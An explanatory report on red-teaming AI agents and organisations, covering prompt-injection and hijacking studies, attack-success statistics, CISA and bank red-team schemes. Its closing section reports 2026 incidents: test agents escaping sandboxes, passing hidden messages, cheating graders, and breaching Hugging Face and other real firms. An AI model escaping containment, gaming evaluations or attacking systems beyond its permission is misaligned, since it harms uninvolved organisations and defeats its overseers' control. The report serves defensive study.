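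None of these programmes has shown that successful attacks became less common. At the end of November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were indications that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and he ordered a review of government defences. CNA reports no link between that attack and any flaw the programmes had looked for, so the attack isn't evidence that the programmes failed. But the assurance that nobody had exploited the flaws in Project Dromos covers only the flaws that the teams found.

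## What attack tests on AI agents have measured

None of the UK exercises attacked an AI agent. Researchers elsewhere have attacked agents since at least January 2025, mostly in tests with simulated email, records and payments. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Published rates range from below 1% to above 80%. They differ because of the attackers' skill, the number of tries and the counting method, as well as the models tested.

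### A study of agent hijacking in January 2025

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the results of testing an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. The institute uses "hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that gets an agent to carry out the attacker's task.

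The testers used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings.

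Both tests used the same model. The 11% result mostly showed that it could resist known attacks, which is useful but is little evidence of how it would do against an attacker willing to spend a few days on the problem.

CAISI also looked at five of the attacker's tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates varied so much that a department deciding what to fix needs the rate for each task. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could enable many further attacks. The attack that steals and deletes the user's largest files, then demands a ransom, succeeded much less often but would do serious damage.

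### One try and many tries

When CAISI tried each of those five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Attackers can often repeat an attack easily, so the success rate for a single try can be misleading.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single try fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

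**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 10 times has a 9.6% chance of getting through at least once. After 100 tries the chance is 63%, and after 500 it is over 99%.

CAISI's figures don't fit the formula. With *p* at 57%, the chance of failing 25 times in a row would be less than one in a billion, so the success rate after 25 tries should have been almost exactly 100%. It was 80% because 57% is an average over easy and hard cases. In an extreme case, an attack that always works on half the tasks and never works on the other half would average 50% after one try and still 50% after 25. Repeating a fixed attack raises the success rate only on tasks where the outcome varies from one run to the next.

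### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on a real product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf and can use websites where the user has logged in. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a CAISI team found two new security vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent. The team first thought that the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them, but then bypassed those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack. The complete attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within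 one business day.

This is a good reason to put software-security and AI specialists in one team. A software tester working alone could have found the two flaws and filed them as harmless, as CAISI nearly did. A prompt-injection specialist working alone could have misled the agent but might not have known about the flaws that let an attacker go on to control a computer.

The same could easily happen with the procurement agent. IT departments often give a flaw a low priority because only an internal account can reach it. An agent that reads suppliers' emails uses an internal account, and outsiders can influence it through those emails, so somebody should review the old ratings before the agent goes live.

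It is one case, though, and nobody compared a mixed team with two separate ones. OpenAI also doesn't say how many runs the 50% is based on.

### Three success rates from one contest

The largest early test was a public contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the security company Gray Swan AI's platform. The UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models for a share of $171,800 in prizes.

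The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a clerk with access to 100 patients' medical records, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's records. In another, a sales agent could not legally charge more than $35 a vial for insulin, and contestants had to make it charge $350. An AI system judged each entry first, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

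Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of them, about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper also gives an average attack success rate of 12.7%, which is the share of user sessions in which an attack succeeded, and a contestant could try more than once in a session. Its conclusion refers to rates near 100%, which count scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Every model failed at least once on every type of target behaviour.

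The results of this contest could be reported as "the agent fails 100% of the time" or as "it resists 97% of attacks". For most organisations, it is more useful to compare the two routes of attack. Contestants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that the agent read.

Afterwards, the organisers tried 4,700 of the better attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models. These rates are higher because the organisers had already excluded the attacks that failed. They show what an attacker could do with a collection of working attacks. This is a realistic worry because attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to beat the others too.

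### The follow-up contest

Gray Swan ran a second contest in late 2025, limited to indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

In most of this contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what it had done. For example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a hostile message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. An organisation that relies on staff to report odd behaviour would probably never hear about such an attack.

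Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Their developers have since replaced both models.

Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded in the second contest, compared with 3.4% in the first. These rates do not reliably show how much agents improved, because the second contest had different models, harder rules and fewer contestants.

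Dziemian and colleagues say their rates are an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to single-turn attacks. Contestants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. But the bound assumes that real attackers are no more skilled than the contestants. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as a measure of security in a real deployment, since contestants chose which models and scenarios to spend time on.

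The contest is now held regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer that took part, lists five more rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. This should bring the tests closer to the systems organisations use.

### Results for models of 2026

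The best models now resist known kinds of attack much better. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026), a security specialist, quotes figures that Anthropic published in July. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The figure was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

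Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', so independent confirmation would help. The figures can't be compared with CAISI's 81%, because the attacks were different, but they offer another check on the formula. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so at least one of 15 independent attempts should have succeeded about 38% of the time. The measured figure was about half that, presumably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

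Less resistant models are still on sale. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs according to an AI judge, or 15.4% according to fixed rules. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview had the highest rate, at 41.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was only 8.4%, but it completed just 52.6% of its legitimate tasks while under attack, compared with 75.0% when not under attack. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a purchasing department.

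Differences of this size are useful to know for an organisation choosing a model, particularly because a more capable model isn't reliably more resistant to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends making such comparisons when choosing a model.

### When no attack succeeds

Fernando Irarrázaval gave some secrets to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and invited the public to extract them by emailing it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in June that nobody had obtained the secrets in 6,000 attempts. The challenge cost $500 in model usage and got a Google account suspended.

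The true success rate could still be above zero. To find out how far above, we can ask which rate would make 6,000 failures in a row quite surprising, for instance a result with only a 5% chance. That means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small values of *p*, the answer is very close to:

**3 ÷ *n***

If every attack in a test fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attacks, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 6,000 failed attacks, the limit is 0.05%. For the 508 failed attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, it is 0.6%, or about one in 170. A team needs about 300 failed attacks in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

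The two formulas can be combined. If the true rate for Irarrázaval's assistant were at the limit of 0.05%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have a 39% chance of at least one success. Willison was impressed by the result but still advises against deploying an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

His caution is right because the rule of three also assumes independent tries with a constant chance of success. Many of the 6,000 emails probably used the same few ideas. If 50 people send versions of the same trick, that is closer to one try than to 50, and the real limit is higher than 0.05%. The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones people sent.

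An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the last one failed, poses a greater threat. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that prompts the agent under attack to diagnose each failure, then has a separate model use the diagnosis to write the next attempt. The system succeeded on 63.2% of tasks, compared with 57.3% when an outside model made the diagnosis. Removing the agent's reasoning from the material used for the diagnosis made later attacks less successful.

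Such an attacker's twentieth try is more likely to succeed than the first, so putting the first-try success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ can give too low a result. The formula can give too high a result when the attack is fixed, as in CAISI's 25 tries. The rule of three is no safer, because an attacker may use a run of failures to learn what will work. A test report is much more useful if it includes the measured success rate after one, ten and a hundred tries, and who or what carried out the attacks.

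### Who decides whether an attack worked

Automated tests need an automated judge, and these judges make mistakes. The best evidence of this comes from a joint exercise by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They first published their results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

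*International Joint Testing Exercise*, the evaluation report by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes an exercise meant more to improve testing methods than to rank models. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were legitimate but contained a hidden instruction, and some were legitimate but easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a file of tweets when one contains a password.

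On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing an honest task or being unable to use its tools, so the remaining 54% and 77% are not attack success rates. Each combination of model and language ran only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

Human reviewers checked two AI judges and disagreed with one on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers. In one case, the agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classed the request as benign. With errors of that size, an organisation can't tell whether a reported fall from 20% to 10% reflects a safer agent or a lenient judge. Where possible, it helps to check the outcome directly, such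 as whether any money moved in the test bank account.

The tools were simulated, and some agents noticed this. One carried out a harmful task while advising people to use such exercises responsibly, and it might have behaved differently if it had believed the task was real. Agents also sometimes copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text without acting on it, which suggested that the testers needed more realistic attacks.

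The UK led a separate strand that measured how well agents could solve hacking puzzles, so its scores are not attack success rates. The results show how unreliable a single run can be. For about half the puzzles in one set of 79, each of the two models succeeded on some of its ten tries and failed on others. The uncertainty fell over the first five tries and changed little after that.

South Korea and Singapore followed the exercise with a joint test of agents in customer service and office work. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* examines whether agents can finish ordinary tasks without leaking sensitive data, a risk that doesn't require an attacker.

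### Human and automated red-teaming

Human testers have made most of the surprising findings so far. They raised the success rate of CAISI's attacks from 11% to 81% and realised that two apparently useless software flaws could work with a hijacked agent. In the late-2025 contest, one person developed a family of attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models with only small changes. However, CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself, so human and automated work already overlap.

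Human attackers, however, cover the scenarios unevenly. Contestants choose the ones where they expect to succeed, and a few skilled people contribute a large share of the successes. An automated attacker can try every scenario the same number of times and repeat the test after a software update, so it is much better for measuring whether anything has changed.

Costs are hard to compare fairly. Prize money came to about $2.80 per successful attack in the first contest and $4.60 in the second, but this excludes spending on organisers and models, and the many hours contestants spent without winning. For an automated attacker, the main costs are computing and the people who build it and check its results. The first run may be expensive, but later runs should be much cheaper. A small public body could reasonably run known attacks automatically and pay skilled people to spend a week testing its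 riskiest agent.

Automated attackers may now also be catching up with humans at finding new kinds of attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that human red-teaming is close to its limit on the most resistant models. They built an attacker made of several teams of AI agents that share notes and scores while they search for an attack that works. It could reliably mislead models, including Google's own, that had looked robust on public benchmarks, and it did better when the attacking models were more capable.

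Their evidence that people have reached a limit is weaker than it sounds. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks from the Gray Swan contests, but these are recorded attacks that contestants wrote for other models. CAISI's result suggests that people who worked on the new models directly would do better.

The automated attacker's success also needs qualification, because the researchers switched off the defences that Google places around its models. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as getting an agent to record somebody's vital signs while it was booking a tutor. They chose these goals because a model that refuses to steal money may do so only because it recognises theft, and might still follow a stranger's instructions when nothing looks wrong.

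Kurakin and colleagues note that steps which are harmless on their own can cause harm together, in reply to the fair objection that most organisations care about theft and not about a stray health record. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but in combination they make a ransomware attack. The false bank details in the earlier examples needed only one routine step.

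### Whether anyone retested the fixes

The two contests and CAISI's first study measured weaknesses but did not track specific fixes. In the ChatGPT Agent case, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, but the account of the case includes no mention of anyone repeating the attack or trying variants afterwards.

The same account describes a better process for a different problem, which was stopping people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help with biological weapons. From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards against this, OpenAI strengthened them in response, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute filed more than a dozen reports and concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This reached the third level of evidence, but for safeguards against a malicious user, so it provides little evidence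 about agents hijacked by a hostile email.

The organisers of the second contest gave developers the successful attacks on their own models. Later rounds use new scenarios and new models, so they are not proper retests. Dziemian and colleagues came closest to a retest by running the same 2,679 attacks on two generations of Google's model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. This is an improvement against those attacks, but it doesn't show how well the newer model would resist new variants, or that the contest caused the improvement.

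Replays also show that one failed attack isn't enough to confirm a fix. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, with nothing fixed in between, many failed. If an attack works half the time, a useless fix has a 50% chance of passing one retest and about a 3% chance of passing five, assuming the runs are independent.

None of these tests measured whether organisations later suffered less harm.

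### From a model's score to an organisation's agent

The ranking of models probably carries over to real deployments better than their exact failure rates do. In the second contest, the ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and the main pattern held when the researchers replayed attacks. But the rates changed with the type of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary software tools and 16.2% when it operated a computer's screen and mouse. Kang and colleagues also found somewhat different rates for GPT-5.1 in two agent frameworks.

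An organisation's agent will differ from the tested agents in its instructions, its memory, the documents it reads and the filters around it, so it could be safer or less safe than they were. A model's score also doesn't account for what the agent has permission to do or whether a person checks its work.

As an invented example, suppose attackers send the procurement agent 200 malicious emails a year, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a false payment.

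| Change to the procurement agent | Chance of at least one false payment in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 63% |
| Switch to a model that attackers fool half as often | 39% |
| Finance phones the supplier, which stops nine false payments in ten | 10% |
| Remove the agent's access to payments and bank details | Close to zero by this route |

In this example, a phone call protects more than a model that is twice as good, and removing the agent's access protects more than either. A skilled, adaptive attacker would raise the first two figures, perhaps by a lot. The call to the number in the signed contract would be less affected, because a better email doesn't let the attacker answer the supplier's phone.

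To replace the invented 0.5% with a measured figure, the organisation would have to attack a test copy of its agent that has the organisation's own documents and permissions.

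## Red-team tests of a US federal agency and of banks

Attacking a test copy of an agent shows what the agent will do, but not whether anyone in finance or IT would notice. Government security teams and financial regulators have studied detection for years by attacking whole organisations without telling most of the staff. The results below don't concern AI agents, but someone misusing an agent would have to get past the same departments.

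### Five months inside a federal organisation

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has the authority to test federal systems without warning. Its July 2024 advisory describes a test of a large, unnamed civilian organisation that took about eight months of 2023. For five months a CISA red team imitated hackers working for a foreign state, and for the other three it worked with the organisation's defenders.

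The team first took over one part of the network through a known web server flaw that the organisation had left unpatched for three months. It had no passwords for the main office network, so it sent phishing emails to employees who regularly dealt with the public and gained access through one of them. The team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. It also found two accounts with wide administrative powers whose passwords nobody had changed for more than eight years.

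The team then took control of the whole office network and reached the organisation's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection. Next, it cracked a password at a partner organisation and, through that partner, got into a computer at a second one. CISA says ordinary assessments rarely test paths between organisations because of network ownership, legal agreements and vendors who reveal little about their systems.

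After reaching its main goals, the team tried to attract attention by imitating a wider and often less skilled range of attackers, but that didn't work either. A bug in the team's own software sent 8 GB of data out of the network in one afternoon, and the organisation's tools didn't flag it as unusual. After five months, CISA told the security operations centre, which watches for attacks, about the test. Until then, the organisation had not asked CISA whether any suspicious activity was part of a test, and it did not seem to be investigating.

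### What the separate teams had noticed

CISA says its team went undetected for those five months, but several parts of the organisation noticed something at some point. Security software caught some of the team's tools, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network without the security centre knowing. The forensic analysts' report on the break-in through the web server covered only the vulnerable servers and left out what the administrators had seen. The advisory doesn't date all of this work, so some of it may have followed CISA's announcement.

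Other gaps came from how the organisation had divided the work. Its defenders did not monitor one common route out of the network because they believed their parent body was doing it. The security centre could not update its detection rules quickly because several IT groups shared responsibility for the tools. Staff also discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the red team controlled. When administrators started examining one of the team's programs, the team saw this and reinstalled the program elsewhere.

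In CISA's test, some parts of the attack looked suspicious, unlike in the procurement scenario, where each department saw a part that looked harmless. The organisation still didn't put them together. We can't tell how much sooner a better-connected organisation would have caught the team, because this is one case and CISA is judging the effects of its own attack. But the administrators' investigation is fairly direct evidence that the split between teams mattered, since the security centre could have acted on that investigation.

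### Three months of working together

CISA then met the organisation's technical staff every week. It withheld the names of its files and the addresses it used so that the defenders would learn to recognise an intruder's behaviour. They had been relying too much on lists of known signs, and they were used to catching their own internal red team, which kept to particular techniques. After finding one of CISA's programs, they wrote a detection rule that found several similar programs but none of the six other kinds CISA was using. A filter that blocks one wording of a prompt injection has the same weakness.

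CISA says the joint work measurably improved response times, though it gives no measurements. Once staff reviewed alerts every day, they spotted new attempts to move around the network. The organisation repaired firewalls that someone had accidentally misconfigured or switched off, and rebuilt whole groups of servers. It also deleted more than 30% of its service accounts, which software uses to log in, and changed most of the passwords on such accounts. AI agents often run under service accounts, so the same clean-up would help an organisation that plans to deploy agents.

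This reached the second level of evidence and part of the third. The defenders caught new attempts, but they knew by then that a red team was on the network, which makes detection much easier. The advisory doesn't describe a second covert test.

The red team told a few trusted contacts about the unpatched web server soon after breaking in, but the organisation took more than two weeks to apply an existing patch. By about that time, code for exploiting the flaw had become public. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited it.

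### Covert tests and announced tests

A test can surprise an organisation's leaders, its defenders, or both. CISA gave the federal organisation no notice, but its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test that a critical infrastructure organisation requested. Leaders who request a test can still keep it from the defenders, and the results depend mostly on whether the defenders know about it.

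An announced test usually finds more flaws than an unannounced one, because the testers don't have to spend time hiding, staff can explain how a system works, and the organisation can fix each problem as it comes up. But everyone is watching for an attack, so the test shows little about how they work on an ordinary day. If the federal organisation's defenders had known when to expect CISA, they would probably have read their alerts, and the test would not have revealed that they usually left them unread.

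### How regulators test banks

Financial regulators use a version of red-team testing in which only a few people at the bank know about the test. The UK regulators' scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014 and covers banks, insurers and the companies that operate markets and payment systems. A regulator can ask a firm to take a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also volunteer.

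The EU's counterpart is TIBER-EU. National authorities choose whether to adopt it, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires large banks classed as significant institutions to undergo this kind of test at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025). According to the European Central Bank's guide for those institutions (ECB (2025)), only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU.

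Both schemes start by forming a control group, which TIBER-EU calls a control team, made up of the only people at the firm who know about the test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends choosing senior people from the top of the chain that handles security incidents, and usually just one expert for each system under test. If an employee escalates an alert, it should then reach someone who knows whether the red team caused it. The group manages the risks and can halt the test at any time, which may be necessary because the attack takes place on the live systems that customers use.

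Next, under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, an outside company gathers threat intelligence. It studies the firm as an attacker would, looking for leaked data, exposed servers and useful details about employees. It also works out which criminals or states might plausibly attack the firm and how they have attacked others, then turns its findings into scenarios aimed at important services. The regulator comments on the scenarios before the attack begins. Each step of the attack must trace back to a scenario, and each scenario to a service whose failure would matter, so the testers can't spend their time on unimportant systems.

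The red team then attacks. Real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law, so both schemes let the control group give a stuck team a "leg-up", such as a working account. The testers record the help and carry on. If the intelligence company finds a serious flaw before the attack, it tells the control group immediately. The firm can fix the flaw and the testers can still simulate it, so secrecy doesn't have to leave customers exposed.

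Firms being tested have a reason to want a flattering result. Under the CBEST guide, testing companies should therefore tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of warning its defenders, leaving out vulnerable systems or pressing for a positive report. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) lets the authority's test manager refuse to recognise a compromised test.

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
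| **Attack** | About 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| **Work with the defenders afterwards** | Interviews to assess how well they detected and responded to the attack | A joint replay and a further joint exercise, both within 10 weeks |
| **Remediation plan** | The firm drafts it and agrees changes with the regulator | The firm submits it within 8 weeks of the authority assessing the test reports |
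| **Follow-up** | The regulator tracks the repairs, often for 6 to 12 months or longer | The firm's supervisor may follow up |

### The joint replay

In TIBER-EU, the defenders learn about the test when the attack ends. The red team reports what it did, and the defenders write their own report listing which of those actions they detected and what the logs recorded. The two teams then go through the attack together and discuss why each step worked, what might have stopped it, and how much further the attackers could have gone with more time.

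They follow this with "purple teaming", a name that combines the attackers' red with the defenders' blue. The teams can discuss alternative attacks or walk through the systems to examine issues that the test didn't reach. The ECB made purple teaming compulsory when it aligned TIBER-EU with DORA. Its guidance, *TIBER-EU* (2025), says the exercise helps the two sides find weaknesses together and add them to the remediation plan.

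A replay is particularly useful when several teams each saw part of an attack. At the federal organisation, a replay would have put the unread alerts, the administrators' investigation and the red team's actions that week on one timeline.

The remediation plan then lists each weakness with its root cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible and when they should finish. It also has to state the risk of not making the repair, so a manager who decides to leave a weakness alone has to put the consequences in writing.

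### What the tests of 2025 found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests. Its authors counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Most of the weaknesses were basic:

- **Systems:** some computers lacked security updates or had inconsistent settings.
- **Passwords and access:** firms allowed weak passwords, staff kept them in spreadsheets and open file shares, and some accounts had far more access than they needed.
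- **Networks:** firms hadn't separated critical systems well enough, so an intruder could move between them.
- **Detection:** poorly adjusted monitoring missed the early stages of attacks and the removal of data.
- **People:** staff fell for phishing, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

CISA's team exploited several of the same weaknesses at the federal organisation. GovAssure's assessors also found poor monitoring in UK departments, without attacking anything. The best reason to pay for a year-long test is that an attack shows how weaknesses combine. An auditor could have listed the forgotten password file, the eight-year-old passwords and the poorly divided network as three separate items, each of medium importance. CISA showed that together they led to the organisation's most sensitive servers.

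### Whether the same weaknesses return

The UK regulators evidently think weaknesses come back. In the 2025 review, they warn that quick repairs often leave the underlying causes in place, and that causes such as poor asset management "often lead to recurring vulnerabilities". But the review doesn't include a count of the weaknesses that had come back since a firm's previous test. The findings are anonymous and cover whichever firms took part that year, so outsiders can't use them to follow one bank over time.

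CBEST results are hard to compare between years. The 2024 review found weaknesses in firms' threat intelligence operations, especially in connecting the intelligence to their business lines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024). In 2025, most firms rated those operations as their strongest area. They may have improved, but the 2025 group may also have included different firms, and the 2025 review describes the scores as self-assessed. Under the CBEST guide, the outside intelligence company should challenge a firm's scores before agreeing them, but the review doesn't report how much the scores changed as a result.

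CBEST goes further on repairs than many of the exercises described so far, because the regulator tracks the firm's repair plan and the firm must confirm when it has completed each action. The 2025 review also advises firms to check that a repair works in practice and has reduced their exposure. Checking this by repeating the attack would meet the third level of evidence, but the review gives no figures for completed repairs or retests.

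It doesn't compare tested firms with untested ones either. The regulators say CBEST improves resilience, and a bank that finds and closes a path to its payment system is probably safer. But the regulators choose firms partly for their importance to the financial system, so simply comparing those firms' losses with those of untested firms would be misleading. Regulators could learn more by testing a random selection of similar banks first and comparing serious incidents in the two groups before testing the rest, though even that might take years.

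The ECB calls TIBER-EU tests "snapshots" and does not treat them as pass-or-fail. Australia's Council of Financial Regulators warns against using its version, the *Cyber Operational Resilience Intelligence-led Exercises (CORIE) Framework*, to benchmark financial institutions. UK regulators also encourage firms to change testing companies between tests. A new team is more likely to find something new, as CISA's did, but changing teams makes the second test a poor measure of whether the firm has improved since the first.

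### What would change for an AI agent

If a bank tested its procurement agent in this way, the control group would have to keep the test secret from the agent. If the agent can read the bank's email and shared files, it may find the attack plan and mention it in a summary for somebody outside the group. It may also behave differently because it has read that a test is under way. The group would need to plan somewhere the agent can't reach, just as the federal organisation's defenders should have discussed their investigation off the compromised network.

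The threat intelligence would change too. CBEST prioritises probable attacks over theoretical ones, based partly on what real attackers have done. Agents have less history of real attacks, so a strict reading could exclude an attack that has worked in research tests but that no criminal is known to have used on a bank. The intelligence company should probably accept research results as evidence, and should add a list of everyone who can supply text that the agent reads.

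The agent's variable behaviour is a bigger difficulty. An old password that opens a server today will usually open it tomorrow, but a hostile invoice might cause the agent to change a supplier's bank details only one time in five, so the team may have to send it many times. Ten strange invoices in a week may alert a clerk and end the covert test. It makes sense to repeat the attack on a test copy and use the live attempt to find out how people respond. The replay for the defenders also needs a full record of the model version, its instructions, the documents it read and the tools it used, because the same invoice may not produce the same result again.

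Model updates can make the results out of date before the bank has finished acting on them. A CBEST assessment takes 9 to 12 months on average, and TIBER-EU tests are normally three years apart. A bank could keep the attacks from its large test and run them, with variants, whenever the vendor changes the model or someone changes the agent's instructions or permissions. The findings about the organisation should last longer, because a model update won't change whether the finance department phones suppliers.

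The leg-up is the part of these schemes best suited to testing agents. The control group can assume that a prompt injection has already worked and let the testers issue a false request through the agent's account. The test then shows whether finance phones the supplier and whether the security centre asks questions. This method works whatever model the agent runs on. To avoid a real loss, the group could send a small payment to an account it controls, or stop the test just before the money moves.

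The existing schemes seem broad enough to include agents. CBEST covers the key systems behind a firm's important services, and TIBER-EU covers the people, processes and technology behind its critical functions, so an agent that helps run payments could be in scope under either. The 2025 CBEST review mentions AI as a tool for attackers and a source of added exposure for firms, but doesn't say whether the systems tested at any of the 13 firms included an agent.

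## Tests of 2026 that reached real organisations

CISA and the banks' testers were authorised to attack their targets, but in 2026, AI agents undergoing tests broke into organisations that had not agreed to be attacked. Most of the tests were hacking exercises, and the testers had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

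In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI intended each agent's sandbox to have no internet access, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents used the service to get online and to leave messages for one another. From 11 to 13 July they got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks. They ran code on dozens of servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

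The tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

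OpenAI missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents crashed the software service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the route they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way out.

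The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen it in May. CISA's test of the federal organisation had exposed the same kind of gap between teams.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. On 20 July, after another internal alert, the two companies shared what they knew and realised that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers.

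Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent review of only the events from 7 to 13 July. The review therefore did not cover the May and June warnings.

### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents, involving six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes all three:

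- In four runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- In the last, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

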